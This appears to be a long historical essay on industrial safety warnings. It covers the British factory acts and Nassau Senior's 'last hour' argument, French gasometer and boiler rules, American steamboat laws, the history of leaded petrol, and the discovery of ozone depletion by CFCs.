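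Michael Sadler, a Tory member of Parliament, introduced a ten-hours bill and in 1832 chaired a committee that heard evidence from workers. Surgeons also testified about hand injuries caused by machines. Sir Charles Bell, who had toured hospitals, said he was "very much struck with the nature and number of the accidents". William Lutener, a surgeon in Montgomeryshire, said he often had to amputate children's hands and fingers. According to the Victorian Web, factory owners objected partly because the report's grim findings seemed to lack firm data. They also complained that Sadler had published it before anyone heard their side. In the election that December, Sadler lost at Leeds, where Macaulay was one of the winners. Lord Ashley, another Tory, took over the cause in Parliament.

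Sadler's witnesses had not sworn an oath, and the campaign had chosen them, so the complaint was fair, but it does not show that they were lying. The historian Peter Kirby has argued that some of the crippled children in the mills were already disabled, and that their parents sent them there because the work was lighter than other work. In 2023, however, archaeologists led by Rebecca Gowland of Durham University reported stunted growth and disease in the skeletons of pauper apprentices buried at Fewston in Yorkshire, near a mill where they had worked. Many of these children probably came from London workhouses, so poverty must be partly to blame.

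### The owners' accounts

The owners got a new inquiry in 1833, a royal commission that took evidence in the mill districts. The short-time committees called it a "Commission for the perpetuation of infanticide" and refused to take part. They had reason to object, because some workers had to repeat their evidence on oath, while owners could send in written statements drafted in their own offices. But the boycott hurt their cause, because it meant the commission heard about profits almost entirely from the owners.

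Toms and Shepherd (2017), in *Accounting and social conflict*, compared what the owners told the inquiry with their private ledgers. Robert Hyde Greg, who ran Quarry Bank Mill in Cheshire, argued that most of his costs were fixed, so shorter hours would wipe out a good profit. He gave figures only for 1832, a low point for the trade. He described regular charges for the wear of his machinery, but his surviving ledgers, which stop in 1831, show none. One of the commissioners, Edward Tufnell, then cited the accounts of an unnamed mill to show how thin profits were. Those accounts match Greg's ledgers for 1829 to 1831. The family's mill at Bury was making far more at the time, and some of the "costs" at Quarry Bank were rent and interest that the partners paid themselves.

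One commissioner, John Welsford Cowell, surveyed mills independently and found that yarn cost much less to make in Britain than abroad, which weakened the claim that shorter hours would let foreign mills take the trade. The commission set his report aside, but magazines reprinted his findings and campaigners later relied on them.

The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from the mills. It limited those aged nine to thirteen to eight hours of work a day and 48 a week, and gave them two hours of schooling a day. Those from thirteen to eighteen could work twelve hours a day. The most important difference from the 1819 Act was that four inspectors would enforce it. The reasoning was that young children were not free to choose, so the state could protect them without restricting adults. Owners could use children in relays to keep the machinery and the adults who tended it working as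 long as before.

Parliament had at least partly addressed the warning about health but had refused the demand for shorter hours. Adult spinners were worse off as a result, because they hired and paid their own child assistants and now had to take older ones at higher wages. Senior reported that the Act had "increased their labour and diminished their pay".

### Senior's last hour

Senior, a professor at Oxford, toured the cotton district in the spring of 1837 and wrote to the president of the Board of Trade. He thought the spinners had spread an "utterly unfounded picture" of ill treatment to shorten their own day. He considered mill work easier than serving in a busy shop, and had watched girls stand at their machines with folded arms. He predicted that a ten-hours law would be "utterly ruinous". The English cotton industry would first lose its foreign market and in time become "mere matter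 of history". The Spectator reported his main calculation that June.

He imagined an owner with £100,000, of which £80,000 was in the mill and machinery and £20,000 in cotton, coal and wages. The mill made goods worth £115,000 a year. The legal week averaged eleven and a half hours a day, or 23 half-hours, so each daily half-hour yielded £5,000 over the year. He said that the first twenty half-hours "simply replace the capital" of £100,000, the next covered £5,000 of wear and tear, and the last two brought in the whole net profit of £10,000. By this reasoning, cutting the day by an hour would eliminate the profit, and cutting it by an hour and a half would also leave the owner unable to replace worn-out machines.

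The mistake is in the first twenty half-hours. The £80,000 in buildings and machinery does not need replacing every year, and he had already set aside £5,000 for wear. The £100,000 that the mill must earn back is its yearly spending on cotton, coal and wages. It has only £20,000 for these, but by his own account it spends that money, sells the goods and spends it again in rather more than two months, or about five times a year. Five times £20,000 is £100,000, and the figures he chose happen to make this equal to the owner's total capital.

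A mill that stopped an hour earlier would spin less cotton and burn less coal. Its wage bill would also fall in step with output, since most cotton workers earned by the piece.

| Per year | 11½ hours | 10½ hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods sold | £115,000 | £105,000 | £100,000 |
| Cotton, coal and wages | £100,000 | £91,304 | £86,957 |
| Wear and tear | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | £8,696 | £8,043 |
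| Net profit by Senior's reasoning | £10,000 | nothing | loss of £5,000 |

Losing an hour costs the owner 13 per cent of his profit, and losing an hour and a half costs about 20 per cent. On these figures, the day would have to fall below eight hours before he lost half his profit. If instead a quarter of the £100,000 was wages and he still paid them in full for the shorter day, he would make a profit of about £4,800 at ten hours.

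Senior nearly saw this when he considered a thirteen-hour day. He allowed that the owner would need about £2,600 more for cotton and wages, which is the right addition to a stock of £20,000. But the owner would spend that sum five times a year, or £13,000 in all, to make £15,000 of extra goods. Profit would rise by about a fifth, whereas Senior calculated that it would more than double.

DeLong (2018), in *Senior's 'last hour'*, also attributes the blunder to a failure to notice that a mill working shorter hours needs less working capital. Karl Marx had already made this point in *Capital Volume One*, where he told the owners that with a shorter day the use of cotton and machinery would fall in proportion, and that "You gain just as much as you lose." He added a longer argument from his own theory of value, which the refutation doesn't need. *The discovery of surplus value* replies more briefly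 that if the last hour made all the profit, owners could have employed people for that hour alone.

The owners' fear had some basis, though. Toms and Shepherd reworked the detailed accounts of Henry and Edmund Ashworth, two Lancashire owners on Greg's side, and found that cutting the working week from 69 hours to 60 would have reduced their profit by a quarter if nothing else changed. That was a good reason to write to a minister, but it was far from the end of the industry.

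### The Acts of 1844 and 1847

Leonard Horner, the factory inspector for Lancashire, disputed Senior's figures in a letter printed with them. He warned that when owners discuss their profits "their object always is to show for how little they work". He also thought the 1833 Act was failing in places because at least half the children certified as thirteen were younger. But he agreed with Senior that a ten-hour day would have "the most fatal consequences", and that workers would suffer first. He changed his mind over the next few years, as he collected accounts from mills and followed trials at Preston in which shorter hours did not reduce output. By 1844 he was working with Ashley for a ten-hours bill.

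Some mill owners also supported the campaign. John Fielden of Todmorden and William Kenworthy of Blackburn both worked in weaving districts, where power looms had put handloom weavers out of work. Fielden had seen riots in 1826 and turned scores of weavers away from his mill every week. Kenworthy had invented an improvement to the loom, and wrote that inventors' lives were often in danger because new machines had brought only more drudgery. Both hoped that a legal limit on hours would spread the work, calm their towns and bind their competitors too. Fielden had heard Owen lecture in the 1830s and was persuaded that an employer could shorten hours and still do well.

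Kenworthy calculated in 1842 that cutting the working week from 69 hours to 60 would add three-eighths of a penny to the cost of a pound of yarn and a farthing to a yard of cloth. Fielden read the figures to the Commons in 1844 and asked whether the trade was "so near ruin" that a farthing would finish it. Toms and Shepherd think the campaigners' figures were the more accurate, but their own evidence is mixed. The campaigners put fixed costs at about 0.3 pence a pound of yarn, and the owners who gave evidence in 1833 put them at about 1.5. The Ashworths' ledgers, on the historians' reading, give nearly 1.9. The Ashworths doubled that figure in their draft reply to Kenworthy, so they exaggerated, but the campaigners were further out. Fine yarn also costs more per pound than coarse, so comparisons between mills are rough. The campaigners were right on the most important point, that a mill could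 afford a shorter day.

The Act of 1844 brought women under the twelve-hour limit, cut younger children's hours to about half a day, and required owners to fence dangerous machinery. Ashley's ten-hour clause failed that year after the government strongly opposed it. Macaulay, who in 1830 had told the state to leave industry alone, spoke in the Commons for the ten-hour day in 1846. He said that if Britain lost its place in trade, it would be to a more vigorous people, not to "a race of degenerate dwarfs". Fielden carried the bill in 1847, limiting women and young people to ten hours a day. Some owners then used them in relays to keep the men at work, and in 1850 Parliament settled on a fixed working day with a total of sixty hours a week.

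Senior's warning proved wrong. In the samples of cotton firms that Toms and Shepherd examined, the return on capital averaged 6.6 per cent from 1836 to 1847 and 11.8 per cent from 1849 to 1860. Trade was booming in the later years, so the law did not cause the rise, but the industry was not ruined. A factory inspector named Howell remarked in 1855 that if Senior's calculation had been right, every cotton mill in the kingdom "would have been working at a loss since the year 1850". Marx, who quotes Howell, adds that Senior later supported the factory laws energetically.

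Adult workers kept the campaign going after 1833 because they wanted shorter hours for themselves. That year's Factory Act brought in inspectors and an eight-hour limit for young children, which might have satisfied people who cared only about children, but the adults had gained nothing and went on organising for another fourteen years. Concern for children's health also gave Tory landowners and Anglican clergymen a reason to campaign with trade unionists whose other aims they feared. Friedrich Engels complained in 1850 that the ten-hours movement was "an excellent meeting ground" for reactionaries and workers.

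Joining the protection of children to a shorter day for adults let opponents question the motive behind every report of an injured child. After a few days among the owners, Senior called the reports unfounded, citing the spinners' wish for a shorter day. He was right about what the spinners wanted, but a surgeon who had amputated a child's fingers had no such interest. Joining the two demands also made it easy for ministers to grant one and drop the other. Owners told Senior that spinners then deliberately kept children late or away from school, to make the 1833 Act unworkable and force a ten-hours law. The owners were hostile to the spinners, and Horner blamed false ages for more of the trouble. If the owners were even partly right, some adults were holding back a protection for children because it did nothing for adults.

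### The fencing dispute of 1855

Overhead shafts carried power from the engine to the machines, and they could drag a worker round if they caught a sleeve or a loose belt. For ten years after 1844, inspectors often let owners leave the higher shafts unfenced. When the government told inspectors in 1854 to insist on fencing, owners in Manchester formed the National Association of Factory Occupiers to resist.

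Charles Dickens, who had attacked mill owners in his novel *Hard Times* the year before, printed a series of articles on factory accidents in his magazine *Household Words*. *Fencing with Humanity*, from April 1855 (Dickens Journals Online), says that more than 2,000 accidents had happened in factories in half a year, that machinery had killed 21 people, and that the law already obliged owners to prevent all but about a hundred of the accidents. Owners tended to blame the workers' disobedience. The article replied that the masters were disobeying the law, and quoted a factory manager who said that every shaft could be fenced, and that the gentlemen who calculated the expense "have not got to handle the scraps".

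Harriet Martineau, a well-known writer on political economy, argued the other side. *Hard Times and the Factory Controversy* recalls that Dickens had been glad to have her in *Household Words* when he founded it, but she had already quarrelled with the magazine over a story with a villainous Catholic priest (Martineau Society, 2023). Her pamphlet *The factory controversy* (1855) gave "a warning against meddling legislation". She objected that most of the accidents in the total had nothing to do with shafts, and that the law had no business guarding adults against their own carelessness. She was not a mill owner, which should have made her more credible, but the owners' association published the pamphlet, so readers could discount her as easily as Senior had discounted the spinners.

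Her objection to the total, which counted crushed fingers together with deaths, was reasonable. Nearly 700,000 people then worked in British textile factories, so machinery killed about one in 16,000 of them a year. The risk to each worker was small, but casing a shaft was cheap, and the manager who wanted the shafts fenced knew what that involved.

No mass movement campaigned for fencing as one had for shorter hours. In 1856 Parliament gave the factory owners most of what they wanted. It sent disputes about fencing to arbitration and required owners to fence shafts only where women, young people and children were likely to come into contact with them. For ten years a law framed around children had also shortened the working day for men, but the new law did not protect the men who climbed up to oil the shafts.

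## 1820s to 1850s: warnings about exploding boilers and gasworks

Unfenced factory shafts killed workers one at a time, but a bursting boiler or gas tank could kill dozens at once, including passengers and neighbours. In the 1820s the French government wrote detailed safety rules for both boilers and gas tanks, and the American government followed with laws on steamboats in 1838 and 1852. Britain had far more boilers than France, but mostly left safety to their owners.

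The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz argues in *Happy Apocalypse* (English edition 2024) that early industrial societies saw the dangers of new technology and debated them openly, then went ahead after setting up rules and expert bodies that made the dangers acceptable. He calls this "disinhibition", a term for anything that removes the worries holding people back, such as a permit, an official inquiry or a reassuring theory. In an extract published as *Modernity and the Climate Crisis*, he describes two phases, "contemplating danger and normalising it". He argues mainly against the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who held that societies had only recently begun to question the risks they create. In *Beyond "Transitionism"*, an April 2026 interview with Cambise, François-Mansuy and Valpione, Fressoz said, "Risks are chosen knowingly. Now and then."

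Eugène Huzar, a French lawyer, published *La Fin du monde par la science* ("The End of the World through Science") in 1855. He had seen an explosion kill a man who was demonstrating how to solidify carbon dioxide. He concluded that scientists learn only from results and so cannot foresee what ever more powerful inventions will do. Within a century or two, he wrote, railways and factories would emit billions of tons of carbon dioxide, which might "trouble a little the world's harmony". He also feared that mining coal could tilt the earth's axis. He wanted scientists to prove big projects harmless before starting them, and a world council to license them. Fressoz (2007) reports in *Beck Back in the Nineteenth Century* that all the major French periodicals reviewed the book, most of them favourably, so such fears were hardly eccentric at the time.

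### The gasometer in the Faubourg Poissonnière

Gas companies made lighting gas by heating coal in closed vessels and stored it in a gasometer, an iron bell that rose and fell in a tank. In 1821 the Paris prefect of police, d'Anglès, authorised the engineer Antoine Pauwels to build a gasometer near the grand boulevards. D'Anglès was later a shareholder in the company. The gasometer held 200,000 cubic feet, ten times as much as the largest in London.

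The gasometer's neighbours were rich and well connected. Their leader, Baron Walckenaer, was an official of the Conseil d'État, the state's highest administrative body. One pamphlet warned that a single malfunction threatened six hundred thousand citizens. Opponents also recalled the gunpowder works at Grenelle, where an explosion in 1794 caused more than a thousand casualties. Walckenaer conceded that a gasometer explosion was very improbable, but asked "who knows the exact measure of this probability?" He argued that the harm would be too great to accept any uncertainty, so Paris should have no gasometers. The neighbours added that insurers would cover neither their houses nor the gasometer.

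The experts of the Academy of Sciences had helped develop gas lighting, and some had invested in it. They answered that an explosion would be a disaster for the whole neighbourhood but was practically impossible. The English chemist Humphry Davy was less confident, and told the House of Commons in 1823 that small experiments were not a reliable guide to something 100,000 times larger. Neither side could quantify the risk, and the insurers' refusal may only have meant that they had no record from which to price it.

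In September 1823 the Conseil d'État cancelled the permit, ruling that the decision was too important for a prefect. Under a decree of 1810, the government had to decide whether gasworks were a first-class danger, which had to stand far from houses, or a second-class one, which could stand among them. It asked the Academy for a report. Fressoz (2014) shows in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* that the official in charge never considered removing the gasometer. The official sent the academicians the evidence given to the Commons and asked them for remedies. They took most of their precautions from English engineers and the rest from Pauwels's own gasworks.

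The rules of 1824 required rods to stop the bell swaying, a second chain to hold it, a buried tank, constant ventilation and a lightning conductor. An inspector could check these in one visit. Manufacturers and ministers had already cut the proposals that needed continual checking, such as a tap outside each customer's house that the company would have closed every morning. The rules set no limit on size and put gasworks in the second class.

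Two academicians had suggested sparing Pauwels's gasometer but keeping future ones out of towns. Their colleagues objected that companies had already invested six million francs and that the proposal would put one industry under two laws. As a result, the rules the Academy had fitted to one disputed gasometer allowed others like it in every French town.

Gasometers did sometimes explode. One in London killed twelve people in 1865, so the academicians were wrong to think an explosion practically impossible, but the damage fell short of the ruined city the pamphleteers had imagined. The everyday danger was leakage. In the 1840s about a quarter of the gas in Paris escaped, and flames in customers' houses could shoot up a foot or suddenly go out. The outside tap would have dealt with some of these problems.

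### French boilers

High-pressure boilers, which usually worked at five to ten times atmospheric pressure, reached France in 1815. They could do the same work as ordinary boilers with a half or a third of the coal, but engineers could not explain why some burst while the pressure was falling. In March 1822, after Paris newspapers reported explosions in Britain and America, the interior minister banned high-pressure boilers within 70 metres of any house.

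The Paris health council refused to apply the ban. It pointed out that a worker could turn any low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by weighing down the safety valve, so the ban threatened every steam engine in the city. The minister withdrew it and consulted the Academy. In April 1823 a committee that included the mathematician Laplace and the physicist Ampère proposed a second valve out of the worker's reach, and plugs of lead, tin and bismuth that would melt and let the steam escape when it grew too hot. The government made both compulsory that October, along with a test before use and a yearly visit from a state mining engineer.

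An official circular of 1828 then fixed the thickness of the metal. Fressoz believes it contains the first equation to define the legal form of a technical object:

e = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here e is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d is the diameter in centimetres and n is the highest working pressure in atmospheres. The formula uses n − 1 because the outside air pushes back with one atmosphere. A boiler one metre across, working at five atmospheres, needed plates 10.2 millimetres thick. The engineers wanted boilers to withstand ten times their working pressure because they expected the metal to wear. A Manchester owners' association later thought five times was enough.

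Many owners ignored the rules. In 1827 only four of the twenty boilers in the Haut-Rhin, in eastern France, had the plugs. Manufacturers in Mulhouse thought the locked valve was dangerous, since nobody could check whether it had stuck.

The rules also affected who got the blame. If the state had certified the boiler, the likely culprit seemed to be the man who ran it, who had often died in the explosion. French mining engineers blamed workers for a third of explosions, while English insurers in the 1850s blamed them for only a tenth. Both groups had an interest in the answer, because a worn-out boiler reflected badly on the engineer who had inspected it, and insurers sold more policies if owners were liable.

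*The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, Fressoz's background paper for the World Bank, compares boiler explosions in France and Britain. In the 1860s about six boilers in every 10,000 exploded each year in both countries, although Britain had no rules for factory boilers. Among British boilers inspected by an insurance company, the figure was about two. The insurers sent an engineer five times a year, and once a year he looked inside the boiler. Frequent inspection probably did more good than thick plates, though the insurers' customers may have been more careful owners to begin with.

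### American steamboats

In 1824 a boiler explosion on the steamboat *Aetna* killed 13 people in New York harbour. Congress considered a bill but did not pass it. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* calls these laws virtually ineffective, because each applied only to travel within one state. After a boiler explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis in 1830, the federal government paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst.

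The Institute's researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen and exploded. But the Institute printed only 500 copies of the full report, according to *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994), and few people on the rivers read it.

Mashaw (2008) recounts in *Administration and "The Democracy"* that Presidents Jackson and Van Buren both called for a law. The House of Representatives passed one only after the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing 151 people. The law required inspectors to have no financial interest in making engines, but it gave them no standard to apply. Their only income was the $5 that owners paid them for each visit, and many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence,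 but few victims sued, partly because many owners could not have paid. Opponents of regulation still argued that owners and crews had every reason to be careful because they were risking their own property and lives, and the Senate Committee on Commerce recorded this argument in a March 1840 report.

The law that the U.S. Congress passed on 30 August 1852 was much stricter. Every year, inspectors had to test each passenger boat's boilers by filling them with water and pumping it to one and a half times the working pressure. The working pressure of a standard new high-pressure boiler could be at most 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's control, and high-pressure boilers had to have plugs of fusible metal, much as in France. The government licensed engineers and pilots. According to the Waterways Journal's *Subchapter M Is the Latest in a Series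 of Marine Regulatory Systems* (2018), tampering with a valve could bring 18 months in prison.

The rates below come from Langlois and colleagues' yearly figures for boiler explosions on the western rivers, mainly the Mississippi and its tributaries. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Western rivers | 1831–38 | 1839–52 | 1853–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosions a year | 8 | 11 | 6 |
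| Deaths a year | 92 | 111 | 72 |
| Explosions per billion person-miles | 21 | 9 | 2 |
| Deaths per billion person-miles | 246 | 92 | 28 |

The risk per mile also fell steeply after 1838, but Langlois and colleagues found no effect from that year's law once they allowed for a decline already under way. They did find a clear effect from the 1852 law. Their projections imply about 130 explosions from 1853 to 1860 if the earlier trend had continued, but only 47 happened. At an average of twelve deaths per explosion, the law may have prevented about a thousand deaths. That estimate depends on a trend line drawn through 27 uneven years, and better equipment explains some of the improvement. Early boats drove their water pumps from the main shaft, so the boilers ran low on water whenever a boat stopped, and most explosions happened at or near docks. Just before 1852, many owners installed a separate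 pump that kept working when the boat stopped.

In the eight years after the law, deaths from all steamboat accidents fell less, to 65 per cent of the previous total, according to the Waterways Journal. By 1860 boilers were no longer the main danger. Scientific American counted 487 deaths on steamers that year, at least 308 of them in collisions.

### Why boilers got rules and weavers did not

Steamboat deaths were easy to count, and the historian Louis Hunter put them at about 3,270 between 1816 and 1848. But death tolls do not explain when governments acted. France regulated boilers and gasometers before either had caused an accident there. In Britain, boiler explosions killed 822 people between 1852 and 1879, yet Parliament did not regulate factory boilers until 1902. Hunter thought that single shocking disasters moved American legislators more than totals did, and the timing of the *Moselle*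 explosion and the 1838 law supports him. Weavers, by contrast, lost income gradually over years, so newspapers had no single disaster to report.

The victims' influence mattered too. Parliament regulated ships' boilers, which threatened passengers, in 1852, fifty years before it regulated factory boilers, which mostly threatened workers. In Paris the complaints came from property owners. Fressoz looked through three workers' newspapers of the 1840s and found very few articles on accidents or health at work.

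Whether a warning was heeded probably depended most on the remedy. A boiler with a second valve still saved nearly as much coal, so the owner could obey the rule and keep the profit. Owners also had their own reasons to want fewer explosions, and some western steamboat owners asked for a better inspection system. The machines that weavers and spinners petitioned against were profitable because they needed fewer workers, and no safety device could change that. When the remedy for boilers was a ban, as in 1822, industry's defenders defeated it within about a year.

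In 1852 a steamboat mechanic named J. R. Smith wrote that captains had ordered him to do things he knew were dangerous. He wanted the right to refuse such orders and to insist on repairs, so his demand was about power at work as well as safety. The rules in France and America instead put valves out of the engineman's reach.

### How far Fressoz's argument holds

Evens (2025), reviewing *Happy Apocalypse* in the journal *Technology and Culture*, praised the depth of its evidence but criticised its broader claims and its focus on France and Britain. The American case supports the criticism. In France, the Conseil d'État had cancelled Pauwels's permit and the minister had banned high-pressure boilers from towns. Safety rules replaced these stricter measures and, Fressoz argues, let both technologies back in. In America, the 1852 law replaced a weak one, and far fewer people died. Steamboats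 had spread there without any official reassurance, so the owners hardly needed rules to make the danger acceptable. They still gained something from the law, because Congress agreed to drop the clause that made an explosion evidence of negligence.

Almost any rule short of a ban can be described as normalising a danger, but this description is informative only if a ban or a stricter rule was a real possibility.

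Fressoz himself gives the rules more credit in his World Bank paper. While Paris was building to a standard, one London gasworks stored gas in huge sacks and another in old beer barrels, and London had no board to supervise gas safety until 1872. In his 2007 article he concluded that opposition to technology was essential to making it safer. His example was the soda factories near Marseilles, whose acid fumes ruined crops for miles. At Septèmes, landowners sued so persistently, and won such large damages, that one manufacturer dug tunnels half a mile long through the chalk hills to absorb the fumes. In towns where people seldom sued, the factories went on polluting.

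## 1921 to 1987: leaded petrol, the ozone layer and later counts of false alarms

In December 1921 researchers led by Thomas Midgley at General Motors found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead in a gallon of petrol stopped "knock", the rattle of an engine whose fuel ignites too early, for about a penny. Knock had kept car makers from building more powerful engines. Unlike a burst boiler, which killed people at once and left no doubt about the cause, the lead harmed most of its victims too slowly for anyone to notice. According to Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl*, Midgley estimated in 1923 that the additive could earn about $36 million a year.

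Physicians had known for centuries that lead was a poison. In October 1922, before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service of "a serious menace to the public health" from lead dust in busy streets. Rosner and Markowitz describe in *A 'Gift of God'?* how one official wanted the Service to run experiments, but another objected that they would take perhaps a year, that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk, and that the industry could supply the data. Hugh Cumming, the Surgeon General, then asked the chemical company DuPont, a partner in the venture, whether anyone had considered public health. Midgley replied that they had given it "very serious consideration" although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

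General Motors paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The Bureau agreed not to talk to the press during the work, and later agreed to let the company comment on its papers. In 1924 it gave the right to approve them to the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey had just set up to sell the lead additive. Bureau staff deliberately left the word "lead" out of their own letters.

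### The deaths at Bayway

The first clear evidence that the additive was dangerous was the poisoning of workers who made it. Of the 49 people in the section of Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey that produced it, five died between 26 and 30 October 1924, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations and other signs of severe lead poisoning. A supervisor told the *New York Times* that the men "probably went insane because they worked too hard". Midgley called in reporters, poured the additive over his hands, and blamed the injuries on workers who had ignored instructions.

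Reporters and campaigners then learned that at least six men had died in other plants since September 1923, two at General Motors' laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, and four at DuPont's works at Deepwater, New Jersey. More than 300 workers had been poisoned at Deepwater. Workers there called it "the House of the Butterflies" because so many of them snatched at insects that were not there. Hardly anyone outside the companies had known. A local editor said that DuPont suppressed news about the plant, and New Jersey's labour commissioner said nobody had told him that the Bayway men were in danger. So the companies had known for a year that the chemical was killing workers, while motorists were buying the petrol.

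The Workers' Health Bureau, a pro-labour group that studied industrial disease, said the deaths showed a danger to the public as well as to workers, and called for united opposition to lead in petrol. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales. The companies answered that the workers had handled the concentrated chemical, while motorists would be exposed only to a very dilute form. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines supported the companies with a report calling the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton, a Harvard physician and the country's leading authority on lead poisoning at work, objected that the Bureau of Mines had kept its test animals in well-ventilated cages, where lead dust could not collect.

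Some of the reassurance came from people with undisclosed interests. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department advised the Workers' Health Bureau while Ethyl was paying him as a consultant, and he secretly passed the group's criticisms to the government. He also wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* reporting "complete safety" for the public.

### The conference of May 1925

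Cumming called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925, and more than a hundred people came from industry, universities, health departments and the labour movement. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925), he told them that no federal law would let his Service control such a substance, even if it proved harmful. He was relying on the companies' assurances that compulsion would be unnecessary.

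Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, summarise the industry's case that leaded petrol was essential to American progress, that all innovation carried risks, that careless workers had caused the factory deaths, and that nobody had shown any harm to the public. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. A physician named Touart, who had treated many of the Bayway men, wanted sales to stop until someone had conclusively shown that the petrol was not poisonous. Hamilton said that a factory could take precautions, "but how can you control the whole country?"

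Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an expert on exhaust fumes, had made the most accurate forecast in a speech the month before, in April. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes him as saying that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government recognised the danger. But after the Bayway deaths he had also told newspapers that a faulty car on Fifth Avenue could cause "mania to persons along the avenue", which never happened. Hayhurst told the conference that if the petrol was dangerous, 27 months of public use should have produced some poisonings. This was a fair answer to the Fifth Avenue alarm, but not to the danger of a poison that built up over years.

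Each side asked for proof that the other could not give. Henderson had said that nobody should sell the petrol without "absolute proof" that it was harmless, which no study can supply. The companies wanted proof that it harmed the public, but methods for measuring small amounts of lead in air or blood were not widely available until the late 1960s, according to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*. The outcome therefore depended on which side had to prove its case, and the companies were already selling the petrol.

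The companies also said that they had no alternative. Midgley told chemists in April 1925 that tetraethyl lead was the only material available, although in 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting using a fuel blend with 30 per cent alcohol and praised its "tremendous advantages". Kovarik shows that the companies discussed alcohol and benzene blends in memos throughout these years, so the claim was false. It is less clear whether the alternatives were as cheap. In 1921 Midgley put alcohol from farm waste at two dollars a gallon, while the Ford company told one of the Surgeon General's advisers that it cost between 10 and 20 cents.

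Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated. In seven months they examined 252 drivers, garage hands and other workers, and found some damage to red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. To estimate how much lead would reach the streets, they relied on an Ethyl laboratory test in which most of it seemed to stay in the engine. In January 1926 they reported that there were "at present" no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". They asked for public money to continue it, but the government never paid for it.

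### Kehoe's threshold and Patterson's ice

For the next forty years the companies paid for almost all research on lead in petrol, and Robert Kehoe directed much of it. He had spoken for the industry at the conference, and he became Ethyl's medical director while running a company-financed laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. He taught that lead was naturally present in the body, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no harm below a threshold, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. The public, he said, was far below that level. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, which it called "entirely safe".

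Kehoe based his claim that lead was natural on finding it in people who did not handle the additive. He first found lead in the excreta of factory workers who did not handle it but worked in the same plant as men who did. Critics pointed out that the whole plant was contaminated. He then found lead in the people of a farming village outside Mexico City, and in their food and utensils. He had shown that lead was common, but he took this to mean that it was natural and therefore harmless.

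Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, exposed the mistake while measuring lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the earth. Lead from the air, his clothes and his hair kept contaminating his samples. He built a laboratory clean enough to exclude it, and found that earlier scientists had mistaken modern contamination for the natural background. In 1965 he wrote that the northern atmosphere contained about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. Kehoe, who reviewed the article before publication, thought Patterson "woefully ignorant" but recommended printing it so that others could demolish it. Patterson lost research funding and nearly lost his job. His later samples of Arctic ice and deep-sea sediment confirmed that lead levels had risen with industry.

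Patterson's measurements did not show how the extra lead affected people. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician who later wrote the history with Gee, reported in 1979 that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored about four points lower on intelligence tests than children with less, though none of them had obvious symptoms. Between 1976 and 1980 the average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third as refiners put less lead in petrol. Kehoe had held that people absorbed far more lead from food and drink than from the air, so the fall was strong evidence against him. Scientists now link harm in children to blood lead levels of 5 micrograms per decilitre and below.

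American officials acted before most of this evidence existed. In February 1972 the new Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on health grounds, reading the Clean Air Act as not requiring "irrefutable evidence of harm". *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* describes how the official who drafted the limits had trouble finding scientists willing to support him in public. The industry challenged the limits in court and lost. Health was only part of the reason that lead disappeared. The Oxford Lead Symposium notes that car makers also needed unleaded petrol because lead ruined the platinum in catalytic converters, which they were about to fit to reduce smog. Leaded petrol left the American market by 1986, and no country now sells it for cars.

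### The ozone layer

Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. They seemed ideal because they did not burn, poison people or react with anything. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, explained why that stability was a danger. Nothing near the ground destroys the gases, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), and then gives it up to a loose oxygen atom:

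Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine is unchanged by the reaction and can react again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Since the gases last for decades, much of the damage would come after people had stopped using them.

Manufacturers replied that this was an untested theory and that nobody had measured any loss of ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, promised in 1975 newspaper advertisements to stop making the gases if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. The United States still banned them from most spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew. Anyone who wanted to wait could also cite the changing forecasts. The National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss at about 7 per cent in 1976, more than 16 per cent in 1979 and only 2 to 4 per cent in 1984.

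In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels over their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on ice particles in polar clouds. The industry had been right that the forecasts were unreliable, but the forecasts had underestimated the loss.

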